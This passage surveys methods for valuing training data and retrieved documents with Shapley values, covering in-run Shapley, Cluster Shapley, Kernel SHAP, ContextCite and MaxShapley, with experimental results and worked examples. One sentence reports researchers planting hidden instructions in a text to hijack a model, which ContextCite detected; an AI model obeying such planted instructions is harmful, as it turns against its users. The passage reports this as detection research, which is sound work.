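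The first-order formula scores a coalition by adding up one fixed amount for each example in it. An example's marginal contribution is therefore the same for every coalition, so its value doesn't depend on how we weight the coalitions. Within an update, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out value are identical. Wang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but their proof includes the step it depends on. They also note that their first-order values match an ideal version of TracIn, an earlier method that doesn't use game theory.

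A model with one parameter shows what the approximation loses. Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and the validation loss is half its squared distance from 10. A and B are identical examples that both move the parameter towards 10. With a step size of 0.1, an update on either example lowers the loss by 9.5. An update on both lowers it by 18 rather than 19, because the examples are slightly redundant.

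| Value in the update | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order in-run value | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Second-order in-run value | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Exact Shapley value | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Exact leave-one-out value | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17 |

The first-order value doesn't account for the overlap. The second-order term corrects for it, and does so exactly here because this loss has constant curvature. Wang and colleagues say that if the training set contains many copies of an example, this term spreads the value among them. But it does so only for copies in the same batch, and in a corpus of hundreds of thousands of texts, two copies will seldom be in the same batch.

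When copies fall in different batches, the method gives a higher value to whichever comes first. If the model trains on A and then on B, A's first-order value is 10 and B's is only 8.1, because A has already moved the parameter towards 10 and left less room for improvement. The method therefore does account for this redundancy, but across batches it uses only the order that the training run happened to follow, whereas the usual Shapley value averages over all orders. With a single pass through the data, the owner of A would earn more than the owner of B by luck. Several passes through shuffled data would even this out somewhat.

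The validation data must exist before training starts, which *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) lists as a key limitation. Wang and colleagues suggest saving intermediate versions of the model and using them to approximate the values if new validation data turn up later.

### Finding mislabelled data

Later tests of these values followed the design Ghorbani and Zou used in 2019. They gave some training points wrong labels, ranked all the points by value, and inspected them from the lowest value upwards. If the ranking is good, the wrong labels turn up after few inspections.

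| Data | Model | Training points | Wrong labels | Result for leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, spam or not | naive Bayes | 3,000 | 600 | similar to random inspection |
| Photographs of five flowers | logistic regression | 1,000 | 100 | reasonably good |
| Pictures of shirts and T-shirts | small neural network | 1,000 | 100 | similar to random inspection |

Truncated Shapley values needed the fewest inspections on all three. The weak results for leave-one-out are not very surprising, because with 1,000 test cases accuracy can change only in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and removing one email out of 3,000 will often change no prediction. Many leave-one-out values are therefore probably exactly zero, and emails with the same value can't be ranked against each other.

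The other tests used medical records from UK Biobank. Ghorbani and Zou trained one logistic regression to predict breast cancer and another to predict skin cancer. Each used 285 features per patient from 1,000 patients, half of whom were later diagnosed. The breast cancer model was right for 68.7% of new patients and the skin cancer model for 56.4%. Guessing would get 50%, so the skin cancer data had little value to divide among the patients.

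The removal test deleted patients from the training data one at a time and retrained the model. Accuracy fell when patients with the highest Shapley values were removed first and rose when those with the lowest were removed first. The acquisition test added patients from a pool of 2,000 others. A second model was trained to predict a patient's Shapley value from the record, and new patients were added in order of predicted value. Accuracy rose faster than with random additions or with the same procedure based on leave-one-out. Adding the patients with the lowest predicted values didn't raise accuracy and could lower it. Accuracy was measured on a separate group of patients that the valuation had not used, so the gains aren't just overfitting.

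### Choosing a training set

The Biobank results suggested that Shapley values were well suited to data selection, but later results were mixed. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, by Wang and colleagues, cites OpenDataVal, a 2023 benchmark of valuation methods, as evidence both that Shapley values beat random selection and that they perform close to random on some datasets.

Shapley values can do even worse if we change the bridge example. Suppose the cause of the closure is worth 9 points instead of 6, and the date is still worth 4. The Shapley values are then 4.5 for A, 4.5 for B, 4 for C and 0 for D. The two with the highest values, A and B, score 9 together, while the best pair scores 13 and a random pair scores 9.5 on average.

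Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is general. With n sources, there are 2ⁿ − 1 scores, one for each nonempty subset, but only n Shapley values, so very different games can have the same values. For any two training sets and any list of Shapley values, there are games with those values in which either set is the better one. Someone who sees only the values therefore has no guarantee of picking the better set more reliably than a coin toss. The result also covers leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, so it gives no reason to prefer them to Shapley values.

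This is the worst case over all possible games. Shapley values may work better on real datasets, and the experiments suggest that this depends on the quality of the data. On clean datasets, subsets with the highest Shapley values did slightly better or worse than the average random subset, and much worse than the best of 50,000 random ones. When the researchers flipped a large share of the labels, the Shapley subsets matched or beat the best random one. They explain this with a proof that if replacing a bad point with a clean one never lowers the score, every clean point ranks at least as high as every bad one. Selecting the top-ranked points is then optimal when the number selected equals the number of clean points.

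Tian and colleagues reply that Shapley values can work for selection if we don't add them up across validation examples too soon. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate value for every pair of a training point and a validation example. It then builds the training set one point at a time, giving less and less credit for helping an example that the chosen points already cover. In the altered bridge example, it would choose A for the cause and then prefer C for the date, because B helps only with what A already covers. Keeping the values separate takes almost no extra computation, because accuracy is already an average over the validation examples.

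NASH beat both random selection and ordinary Shapley values at every training set size in the main tests, including with noisy labels. This is encouraging for data selection, but it also supports the criticism, because the improvement comes from replacing each source's single number with a long list of numbers, while a payment has to be a single number.

### Results for language models

Tests on language models are recent and still small. Wang and colleagues used In-Run Data Shapley on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as it trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values, even though the Pile's creators had already filtered it. After the researchers removed these texts and retrained the model, it reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Influence functions gave a slightly smaller improvement.

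In another test of in-run Shapley values, GPT-4 rewrote a training text, and the original was ranked among roughly 320,000 texts by its value for the rewritten version. The original's average rank was about 32 when the new text was a heavy paraphrase. When the new text shared only the topic, the average rank was 146 with first-order values, 142 with second-order values, 292 with influence functions and about 20,900 with a keyword search. The two versions of the in-run value hardly differ, as we would expect if overlap within a batch is rare.

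Their method assumes plain gradient descent, but most large models train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update according to past ones. Wang and colleagues treated plain gradient descent as a good enough proxy. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*. They used truncated sampling to estimate Shapley values for the same data and model under both optimisers, and found a correlation of only 0.058. Noise in the estimates would also push the correlation towards zero, so the optimiser may not fully explain the result. They also report two very different correlations, 0.11 and 0.74, between the older in-run values and the true contributions under Adam. The choice of optimiser plausibly affects Shapley values, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

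The paper's version for Adam has a correlation above 0.99 with the contributions it approximates and runs at about 95% of normal training speed. In a repeat of the rewriting test, it ranked the original text 69th on average when only the topic matched, compared with 233rd for the older method. For light paraphrases, a keyword search was best, with an average rank of 1.4 compared with 6.6. Like the older first-order method, the new one treats contributions within an update as additive, so its Shapley and leave-one-out values are also equal within an update.

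Tian and colleagues worked with larger models but less data. They fine-tuned two existing models, BERT and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, by training them further on specific tasks. On two of the three language tasks, ordinary Shapley values beat several older methods, including influence functions, but did not do as well as NASH. The researchers attribute the relatively good results of ordinary Shapley values to the uneven quality of the data, which is consistent with the results on flipped labels.

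### How the choice of method and preprocessing changes values

Before training, analysts usually have to deal with missing entries, such as a patient's unrecorded weight. They can delete the row or column, fill the gap with an average, or predict the missing entry from the others. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, tested whether this routine choice affects data values. They blanked out between 1% and 30% of entries in nine datasets, handled the gaps in twelve ways, and valued the points by truncated sampling, gradient Shapley, leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value.

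The rankings changed under all four rules. On a survey of contraceptive use, truncated Shapley values computed after deleting incomplete columns had a rank correlation of 0.32 with those computed after predicting the missing entries (by Kendall's measure, in which 1 means the same order). Points with no missing entries also changed rank, because the repair changed the data around them.

Some of these changes are less worrying than they look. Deleting a column takes information away from the model, so the values arguably should change. Sampled estimates also vary from one run to the next. Naggita and LaChance call the changes in rank statistically significant, but the usual test for this correlation checks only whether two rankings are unrelated, not whether they differ. The changes still matter in practice because the buyer normally does the preprocessing, and a buyer who can choose among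 twelve defensible methods can choose the one that lowers a particular owner's pay.

Naggita and LaChance propose that anyone who publishes data values should also publish a *DValCard*, a short document that records the data, the preprocessing, the valuation method, the score and the intended use. Their sample card covers gradient Shapley values for 1,600 images of handwritten digits, which took about 24 hours to compute on a laptop. In the card, they advise against using these values to choose data because doing so made the model less accurate.

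### Why finding bad data doesn't show that payments are fair

Most of the favourable evidence for Shapley values on training data comes from using them to find wrong labels or remove harmful points. These tests can't show that the values measure what each owner deserves, for several reasons.

To find bad data, a valuation rule only needs to rank the bad points last. A rule that assigned zero value to every wrong label and the same positive value to every correct one would get a perfect score, even though it only splits the total value equally among the correct points.

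A ranking also doesn't determine the amounts, as Ghorbani and Zou's results show. On the flower and clothing images, gradient Shapley found the wrong labels about as well as truncated sampling did. Yet these are the two datasets on which the two methods' values had correlations of only 0.57 and 0.62, so the owners would have received quite different payments depending on the method.

The tests also don't cover the hard part of dividing money, which is dividing it between good sources that overlap, like A and B. Rules that weight coalitions very differently give such sources different values. A wrong label tends to do harm whatever other data are present, so the same rules can all give it a low value. Researchers can check those values against the labels they flipped, but they have no correct split of the 6 points between A and B to check against.

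Finally, a low value can mean that data are unusual rather than wrong. In Ghorbani and Zou's hospital experiment, groups of racial minorities tended to get lower values. Naggita and LaChance found that truncated Shapley values were often lower for under-represented groups, such as survey respondents with many children. In a dataset of loan applicants, removing the lowest-valued records also reduced the share of women. Changing the score can reverse this effect. When Ghorbani and Zou valued face photographs for a test set with equal numbers of men and women, every photograph with a negative value showed a man, because the training data already had too many men. An engineer can reasonably drop such photographs to improve the model. The negative values are harder to justify to the men pictured, whose data were accurate, and Ghorbani and Zou don't propose paying people exactly according to these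 values.

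## Valuing retrieved documents by re-running the model on subsets

With retrieved documents, researchers can check the amounts a rule pays as well as its ranking. Eight documents have only 255 non-empty subsets, so a researcher can re-run the model on every subset, calculate the exact Shapley values, and measure how far a simpler rule's payments are from them.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan valued retrieved documents this way for questions about Amazon products. The July 2026 version of their study compares exact Shapley values with equal shares, relevance weighting and several ways of estimating Shapley values.

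### Exact values for 48 questions

The experiment used 24 products, from a games console to nail polish, each with at least 323 reviews. Each product had two questions about features that reviewers often mention, and 23 of the 48 questions asked about quality. The retriever picked the eight reviews most relevant to each question, and GPT-4o wrote a summary from each subset of them. GPT-4o also graded each summary four times, from 0 to 10, for how well it covered the relevant information. The value v(S) of a subset S is the average of its summary's four grades, and the empty set scores zero.

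Each question took 255 summaries and 1,020 grades and cost about $1.30. Perplexity was answering over 400 million queries a month in 2025, so valuing the sources for all of them this way would have cost more than $520 million a month. Ye and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a small open model would have reduced the monthly bill to $8.3 million. That would still have roughly equaled Perplexity's monthly revenue in March 2025.

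### Kernel SHAP

One way to use fewer subsets is *Kernel SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017 for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. It estimates Shapley values by regression:

1. Choose some subsets of the documents and score the answer from each.
2. Find one number per document so that, for each subset, the numbers of its documents add up as closely as possible to its score. The numbers for all the documents must add up to v(N).
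3. In judging how close the fit is, give more weight to very small and very large subsets. With n documents, a subset of size s gets this weight:

```
weight = (n − 1) ÷ [ (number of subsets of size s) × s × (n − s) ]
```

The fitted numbers are the estimated Shapley values, and they are exact if the regression uses every subset. With eight documents, a subset of one has 20 times the weight of a subset of four in the regression.

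If we leave out D, we fit the scores of six subsets of the bridge documents, A, B, C, AB, AC and BC, with equal weight. No three document values match all six scores, because A adds 6 points without B and nothing with it. The closest fit gives the Shapley values, which are 3 each for A and B, halfway between 0 and 6, and 4 for C.

A regression on a small sample of subsets can give misleading values. Suppose the sample included only A, C, AB and AC. Values of 6 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C would fit those four scores perfectly, and B's owner would get nothing, because no subset in the sample contains B without A.

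*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* partly remedies this by repeating the regression on many random selections from the subsets already scored and averaging the results. This made the estimates more accurate without requiring more answers from the language model.

### Cluster Shapley

Kernel SHAP doesn't use the text of the documents. Ye and Yoganarasimhan's own method, *Cluster Shapley*, does. It assumes that documents with similar content deserve similar values, and it works like this:

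1. **Embed.** A language model extracts what each review says about the question, and an embedding model turns the extract into a list of numbers.
2. **Group.** The distance between two reviews is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists. The method groups nearby reviews so that no two in a group are farther apart than a chosen limit, ε.
3. **Value the groups.** It joins the reviews in each group into one long document and calculates exact Shapley values for these joined documents.
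4. **Split.** Each review gets an equal share of its group's value.

With m groups, the model has to summarize 2ᵐ − 1 subsets. For the question about the wireless controller, an ε of 0.05 produced six groups, so 63 summaries were enough. Two of the reviews mostly praised the low price, and their exact values were 0.59 and 0.53. The method put them in one group and gave each 0.58.

A standard clustering algorithm may group reviews 1 and 3 together because each is close to review 2, even if 1 and 3 are far from each other. Ye and Yoganarasimhan's version checks every pair in a group and, if any pair is too far apart, regroups the reviews with a stricter threshold. With the standard algorithm, Cluster Shapley did worse than Kernel SHAP once the budget exceeded about 60 subsets.

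In the bridge example, A and B would form a group, leaving C and D each on their own. The three groups require seven answers instead of 15 and still give the exact Shapley values, with A and B sharing 6, C getting 4 and D getting 0. If the limit were loose enough for D to join A and B, each of the three would get 2, and if all four documents formed one group, each would get 2.5. Depending on ε, the results therefore range from exact Shapley values, when every document is alone, to equal shares, when all of them are together.

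### What the error bound guarantees

Ye and Yoganarasimhan prove a limit on how far a document's value can be from its exact Shapley value. When the method calculates the groups' values exactly, the limit is

```
error ≤ L × ε
        + |value of the group − sum of its members' exact values|
          ÷ number of documents in the group
```

Here L limits how much documents' contributions can differ per unit of distance between their texts. If two documents are a distance d apart, with d at most ε, their contributions to any coalition can differ by at most L × d. The first term accounts for the error from assigning equal values to documents that contribute different amounts.

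The second term covers a less obvious error, caused by treating several documents as one. Suppose a fifth document, H, also gives the cause of the bridge closure, but is worded so differently that it isn't grouped with A and B. The exact Shapley values for the cause are 2 points each for A, B and H. Cluster Shapley instead splits the 6 points equally between the two groups, so H gets 3 and A and B get 1.5 each.

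The June 2025 version of the paper gave only the first term as the limit, which is too low in this example. A and B are nearly identical, so ε can be close to zero, but H is off by a full point. The July 2026 version adds the second term but says it is zero for a document alone in its group. H is alone in its group, yet its second term is 1.

The bound is also too loose to help much in setting payments. For reviews up to 0.4 apart, more than 95% of the differences in marginal contribution were at most 2.5 times the distance, which suggests an L of about 2.5. With ε at 0.2, the bound's first term alone would allow an error of 0.5 points, while the average Shapley value was 1.08. The measured error at that setting averaged 0.09.

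### How far each rule was from the Shapley values

The table gives the average error per review over all 48 questions. It gives compute as the share of the 255 subsets that the model had to summarize.

| Rule | Mean absolute error, in points | Mean percentage error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.328 | 157.86% | about 0% |
| Relevance weighting | 0.337 | 31.93% | about 0% |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.70 | 0.231 | 26.49% | 2% |
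| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.50 | 0.191 | 21.05% | 18% |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.20 | 0.091 | 11.85% | 60% |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.01 | 0.038 | 7.47% | 77% |

Equal shares are off by about 30% of the average value. This error is substantial, but smaller than the 50% in the bridge example, where equal shares are off by 1.25 points on an average value of 2.5. When a question is about quality, most of the eight reviews contain a relevant opinion, so their values are more even than those of web pages that either contain a fact or don't.

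Cluster Shapley's most interesting result for a payer is the one at 2% of the computation. It used an average of about five subsets, so most questions had only two or three groups. Even this crude division had 30% less error than equal shares. I suspect it mainly separated useful reviews from irrelevant ones, since the extracts from irrelevant reviews would look much alike. If so, a platform could get much of the benefit by paying nothing for irrelevant documents and splitting the money equally among the rest. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* similarly found that models use retrieved documents in a nearly all-or-nothing way, with high Shapley-style scores for relevant documents and scores close to zero for the others.

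The 2% leaves out the calls for extracts. The method needs a short extract from each of the eight reviews, so at this setting it makes more calls for extracts than for summaries.

Sampling methods did poorly when they could run the model on only a few subsets. Kernel SHAP and random orders of arrival, with or without early stopping, had errors above 0.4, compared with about 0.2 for Cluster Shapley on the same number of subsets. An equal split was closer to the Shapley values than these sampling methods and requires no extra model runs. Beyond about 150 subsets, all the methods performed similarly. A platform that can generate only a few extra answers per query shouldn't use them for a general-purpose Shapley estimator.

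Ye and Yoganarasimhan also tested a combination of grouping and random sampling on 30 documents, too many to compute exact values. They invented a true value for each document in proportion to its relevance score, and scored each subset by summing its documents' values and adding random noise. Relevance weighting would have been perfect in this test, and no document overlapped with any other, so the good results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on real search results.

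### Percentage errors and documents with tiny values

Equal shares and relevance weighting have almost the same absolute error, but the percentage error of equal shares is nearly five times as large. Percentage error divides each error by the document's Shapley value, so it can be very large when that value is close to zero. Ye and Yoganarasimhan add 0.1 to the value before dividing, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

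In the controller question, for example, the eight reviews' values add up to 9.00, so equal shares are 1.125 each. The review about quick shipping and a happy grandson has a Shapley value of 0.17, so its equal share is too high by 0.955 points, an error of 354% even with 0.1 added to the denominator. The most valuable review, at 1.83, gets a share that is too low by 0.705 points, an error of only 37%. The average error over the eight reviews is 81%, and the shipping review alone accounts for more than half of it.

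A high percentage error therefore mostly means that a rule pays for nearly useless documents. This is a fault, but absolute error better measures how much money goes to the wrong owners.

Even so, the low figure for relevance weighting is hard to explain. Eight reviews chosen from hundreds for their relevance will usually have similar relevance scores, so the rule should give them nearly equal shares. The absolute errors fit this, as do the squared errors, which are almost the same (0.396 for equal shares and 0.389 for relevance weighting). The percentage errors should then be similar too. To bring the figure down from 158% to 32%, relevance weighting would have to give the least useful reviews almost nothing and make larger errors on the others. Ye and Yoganarasimhan don't discuss the discrepancy. Until someone explains it, I would rely on the absolute errors, which show no advantage for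 relevance weighting.

### Word counts on one question

The study omits word counts, links and leave-one-out. Leave-one-out would have been easy to add because the researchers had already scored every subset and only needed to subtract one score from another. Links would have been harder because the researchers instructed GPT-4o to cite every review in its summaries, even irrelevant ones, which it was to cite as unrelated to the question. Paying the same amount for each cited review would therefore have split the money equally among all the reviews.

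The paper prints all eight reviews for the controller question with their Shapley values, so we can check word counts for that question. The calculation in this table is ours, not the study's. It divides the same 9.00 points in proportion to the number of words in each review's main text.

| Review | Words | Shapley value | Paid by length | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found it in a store, bought it cheaper online | 26 | 0.59 | 1.76 | 1.13 |
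| Lasts much longer than other brands | 11 | 1.58 | 0.74 | 1.13 |
| Works, unlike one bought on eBay | 25 | 1.83 | 1.69 | 1.13 |
| Likes the colour, and the quality is as needed | 15 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| The original is better than knockoffs | 14 | 1.44 | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| Great product, cheaper than in a store | 11 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.13 |
| Happy with the quality, seller and price | 17 | 1.61 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
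| Quick shipping, and a grandson loved it | 14 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Payment by length does about as badly as an equal split, with an error of 0.54 compared with 0.52. Counting the words in the titles as well lowers its error to 0.52. The largest mistake is on the longest review, which gets three times its Shapley value for 26 words about where to shop. The review about durability gets less than half of its Shapley value because it makes its point in 11 words.

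One question isn't enough to show how well payment by length works in general. These reviews are also unusually similar in length: the longest has less than two and a half times as many words as the shortest. Web pages vary far more, so the errors from paying by length can be larger. In the bridge example, where the longest document is nine times as long as the shortest, payment by length has an average error of 2.5 points, twice that of equal shares.

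### How reliable the exact values are

All of these errors are distances from the exact Shapley values, which are exact only for one set of summaries and grades.

GPT-4o graded its own summaries, and models tend to favour their own writing. The grading instructions include the summaries but not the reviews, so the judge rewards rich detail without being able to check it. The judge also compares several summaries at once, so a grade may depend on the others in the batch. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the same summaries, the resulting Shapley values had a correlation of 0.915 with the originals. This reduces the concern that GPT-4o favoured its own writing, but another model given the same instructions could share its other biases, and the study has no human grades for comparison.

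Changing the model that writes the summaries mattered more. Ye and Yoganarasimhan replaced GPT-4o with a smaller Gemini model and had another Gemini model grade both sets of summaries. Across the questions, the Shapley values changed by an average of 0.42 points and a median of 0.28. The two researchers call the values "broadly preserved", but 0.42 is more than the average gap between the original Shapley values and equal shares. The two figures come from different judges, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests an owner's income could depend as much on which model the platform runs as on whether it uses Shapley values.

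When the researchers used four retrieved reviews instead of eight, those four kept the same ranking for most questions. They didn't report how much the reviews' values changed.

Random variation affects the values too. In a trial with five questions, differences between summaries of the same reviews caused about 53% of the variation in scores, and differences between grades of the same summary caused the other 47%. The main experiment averages four grades but uses only one summary per subset, so most of the remaining noise comes from the summaries. If the noise is similar with eight reviews, a rough calculation from the published variances suggests that repeating the experiment would change a typical Shapley value by about 0.1 points. Cluster Shapley's error at 60% of the full cost is already smaller than that, so reducing it further would probably add little.

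Using exact Shapley values as the reference decides part of the result, because they then have zero error by definition and every other rule is penalized to the extent that it differs from them. Patel and colleagues also use this reference when they test MaxShapley. Ye and Yoganarasimhan call the error of the simple rules a loss of "fairness", but they measure distance from one definition of fairness.

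### Testing values by removing documents

Another test avoids this circularity by removing the highest-valued documents and measuring the effect on the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used this test to evaluate a method that resembles Kernel SHAP. The method removes random sets of sentences from the model's input and records how likely the model is to write its original answer from the remaining text. It then fits an additive model to the results that gives most sentences a value of zero.

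In one example, scoring 32 random subsets was enough to value 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would need 99 scores. Across three collections of tasks, ContextCite with 32 subsets matched or beat leave-one-out and text similarity at finding the sentences whose removal made the answer less likely.

ContextCite gives every subset the same weight, so its values are not estimates of Shapley values. They would be Banzhaf values if the regression used all the subsets and left out the step that sets small values to zero. Like AttriBoT's values, they measure influence rather than usefulness. When the researchers planted hidden instructions in a text to hijack the model, ContextCite ranked the planted passage first more than 95% of the time. This works very well for detecting an attack, but a platform that paid by these values would give the attacker the largest share.

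Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared several such methods with exact Shapley values on ten documents per question. Five documents were relevant, four were on the right topic but didn't help, and one was irrelevant. They also used the likelihood of the original answer as the score. For each question, they searched for the set of two to five documents whose joint removal did the most damage, then checked how many of those documents each method ranked at the top. These are the results for 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, over three small models:

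| Method | Subsets scored per question | Share of the most damaging set found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | all | 70–80% |
| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 71–79% |
| Kernel SHAP | 32 | 67–75% |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 52–62% |

Kernel SHAP does much better here than in the Amazon study. It had a larger budget than the smallest ones there, and this test covers only which documents rank highest, not how much credit each should get. Leave-one-out is the weakest of the four methods, but it uses the fewest subsets, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

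Even exact Shapley values miss at least a fifth of the set of documents whose removal does the most damage. For example, among the bridge documents, removing A and B together does the most damage because the answer then no longer gives the cause. But C has the highest Shapley value, so the top two are C and either A or B, which includes only one of the two documents in the most damaging pair. The test is independent of the Shapley value, but it doesn't measure fair payment either.

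*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues) aims to make better use of a limited number of model runs by choosing each new subset based on earlier results, to focus on the passages that seem most influential. For simple lookups, a modest number of random subsets may be enough. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on 500 tasks in which the model had to find a stored value. With Llama 3, ContextCite identified the right source 82.8% of the time using eight subsets and every time using 64. Text similarity, which is also the basis for relevance weighting, identified it only 57.8% of the time.

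### Near-duplicates and two-step questions

Nematov and colleagues also wrote questions about invented places and people, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. In some cases, two documents gave the same answer in slightly different words. The document that came first in the model's input received the higher value, and swapping the two reversed the result. If owners were paid according to these values, two owners with the same information could earn different amounts because of the order in which the retriever listed their pages.

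Nematov and colleagues call this position bias, but their choice of score may be partly responsible. In their example, the model's answer reused wording from the first document. The score measures how likely the model is to produce that exact wording, so it gives a higher value to the document the wording came from. A judge that graded only the content of the answer might rate the two documents equally. A platform could also average the values over both orders, which would take twice the computation.

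On two-step questions, every method gave more credit to the document containing the final answer than to the one supplying the first step, regardless of the documents' order. In the library example, F, which gives the architect's birthplace, would get more credit than E, which names the architect. Nematov and colleagues consider this a failure to credit the first step.

I am less sure that it is. One of their questions asks for the salary of a planet's most popular actor. The document with the salary also describes the actor as one of the highest earners, so a model could make a good guess from that document alone. Suppose F alone would earn 4 of the 10 points because the model can guess that its subject is the library's architect. The Shapley values would then be 7 for F and 3 for E, which is the correct division for this score because only F is worth anything on its own.

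## Valuing retrieved documents by scoring key points

Every rule in the Amazon study that beat an equal split had to generate extra answers. MaxShapley, the method that Patel and colleagues propose, needs only the answer the user sees. It replaces the value function with a simpler one, for which exact Shapley values take very little arithmetic:

1. The search system answers the query once, using all the retrieved documents.
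2. A language model breaks the answer into *key points*, each a single fact or a single step of reasoning. A second pass removes repeats and details the question doesn't call for.
3. A model judge scores how well each document supports each point, from 0 (no support) to 1 (complete support). Its instructions say that being on the same topic isn't enough.
4. A coalition's score for a point is the highest score of any document in it. The value function adds these scores up over the points:

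```
v(S) = sum over key points of
       weight of the point × best score for that point in S
```

5. The Shapley values for each point, multiplied by its weight and added up, give each document's total. Linearity guarantees that these totals are the Shapley values for v.

In the experiments, every point has the same weight.

### Dividing one point

Suppose three documents score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for a point, so together they are worth 0.9. We can cut the 0.9 into three slices of 0.3. All three documents reach the first slice, so each gets 0.1 of it. Two documents reach the second slice and get 0.15 each. Only the best document reaches the third slice, so it gets all 0.3.

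This works because each slice is a separate game. Any document that reaches the slice can provide its full value alone, so those documents are interchangeable, and the others are null players. The conditions for the Shapley value therefore require the documents that reach the slice to split its value equally. Patel and colleagues' own algorithm gets the same numbers by calculating how often each document arrives after each weaker one.

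| Scores for the point | Shapley values | Leave-one-out values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.55, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.3, 0, 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the second row, a copy of the best document replaces the middle one. The best document and its copy share everything above 0.3, and the weakest document's value doesn't change. The leave-one-out values are all zero, for the same reason as those of A and B in the bridge example.

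A model with all three documents would hardly need the weakest one, so its 0.10 may seem high. But small scores bring little credit when many documents have them. If one document fully supports a point and the judge gives five useless ones a stray 0.1 each, the five together receive only 0.083 of the point.

### How the split into points changes the shares

For the bridge answer, the obvious key points are the cause of the closure and the reopening date. A and B fully support the cause, C fully supports the date, and D supports neither. The judge needs eight scores (four documents for each of two points), whereas an exact calculation by re-running the model needs 15 answers. The shares then depend on the weights and on how the model divides the answer:

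| Key points | Weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cause; date | 0.6 and 0.4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| cause; date | equal | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 0 |
| what failed; why it failed; date | equal | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |

The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the Shapley values from the original value function. Equal weights move one point of credit from A and B to C. If the model splits the cause into two key points, C's share drops to a third, even though the answer and documents haven't changed. Paying by the words attached to links has a similar weakness.

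Patel and colleagues tested part of this by leaving out the step that removes repeated and unnecessary points. They measured how well the top-ranked documents matched those people had marked as relevant, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the step, the average rose from 0.76 to 0.89 on MuSiQue but fell from 0.83 to 0.81 on HotpotQA and from 0.78 to 0.73 on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with graded passages. The step can therefore affect the ranking considerably, and it made the ranking worse on MuSiQue but better on the other two. The test covers only which documents rank highest. Payments can change, as the bridge shares did, even when D stays last in every version.

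### Tests on three datasets

The main experiments used 30 queries from each of three datasets, HotpotQA, MS MARCO and MuSiQue. Each query had six documents, some relevant and some not. The researchers had found many of the original relevance labels unreliable, so two people labelled the documents again. Before discussing their labels, they agreed on 94% of them for HotpotQA and MS MARCO and on all of them for MuSiQue. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers and did the scoring.

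The *Jaccard index* measures how closely a method's top documents match the ones people marked as relevant. It is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either. If people marked two documents, the index compares them with the method's top two. Finding both gives 1, finding one gives 1/3, and finding neither gives 0. MaxShapley's average of 0.76 on MuSiQue would result from finding both relevant documents for about 19 of the 30 queries and one for the rest.

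MaxShapley did better on this measure than leave-one-out, Kernel SHAP (the regression method) and two methods that sample random orders, with similar token use. To reach the same Jaccard index, Kernel SHAP needed 8 to 10 times as many tokens as MaxShapley, and on MuSiQue the two sampling methods needed 17 and 20 times as many. The other methods had an advantage in this comparison, because their judge was given the correct answer and MaxShapley's wasn't.

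Some of the saving may come from how the researchers programmed the comparison. Six documents have only 63 non-empty subsets, so a method that stores its results never has to score more than 63. Patel and colleagues report that MaxShapley needs 7% of the computation of the exact method, so a method that needs 20 times as much as MaxShapley would need more than the exact one. This is probably because, according to the appendix, the program recognised a set of documents in any order for the exact calculation, but treated each new order as a new set for the approximations. In a small trial, storing results in this way tripled the computation. A more careful version of Kernel SHAP might therefore narrow the gap.

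The other comparison used *Kendall's tau*, a rank correlation, to measure agreement with full Shapley values, which were calculated by having the model answer from every subset. Agreement was strong on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and moderate on MS MARCO. But the researchers count a tau of 0.49 or more as strong and 0.26 or more as moderate. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.49 means that about three quarters of document pairs are in the same order, and 0.26 means that 63% are.

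MS MARCO was harder for every method. Kernel SHAP matched MaxShapley's tau on this dataset using only three times as many tokens. Patel and colleagues say that the passages are sometimes confusing even to people, and that the search model had trouble writing coherent answers from them. MS MARCO is the dataset most like ordinary web search, so its results are probably the best guide to what a search company would get.

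Full Shapley values aren't a perfect reference either. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley agreed with the human labels better than full Shapley values did, which the researchers attribute to noise in the judge's grades.

Several figures differ between versions of the paper or within it. The December 2025 abstract gives a saving of up to 8 times over earlier methods, and the later abstract gives 9. The later abstract also describes the computing time as polynomial in the number of documents rather than linear. The number of scores is linear, but the researchers' algorithm for dividing each point takes more steps, though these take almost no time for six documents. The conclusion reports a Jaccard index above 0.9, well above the averages for GPT-4.1. This figure may refer to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did notably better.

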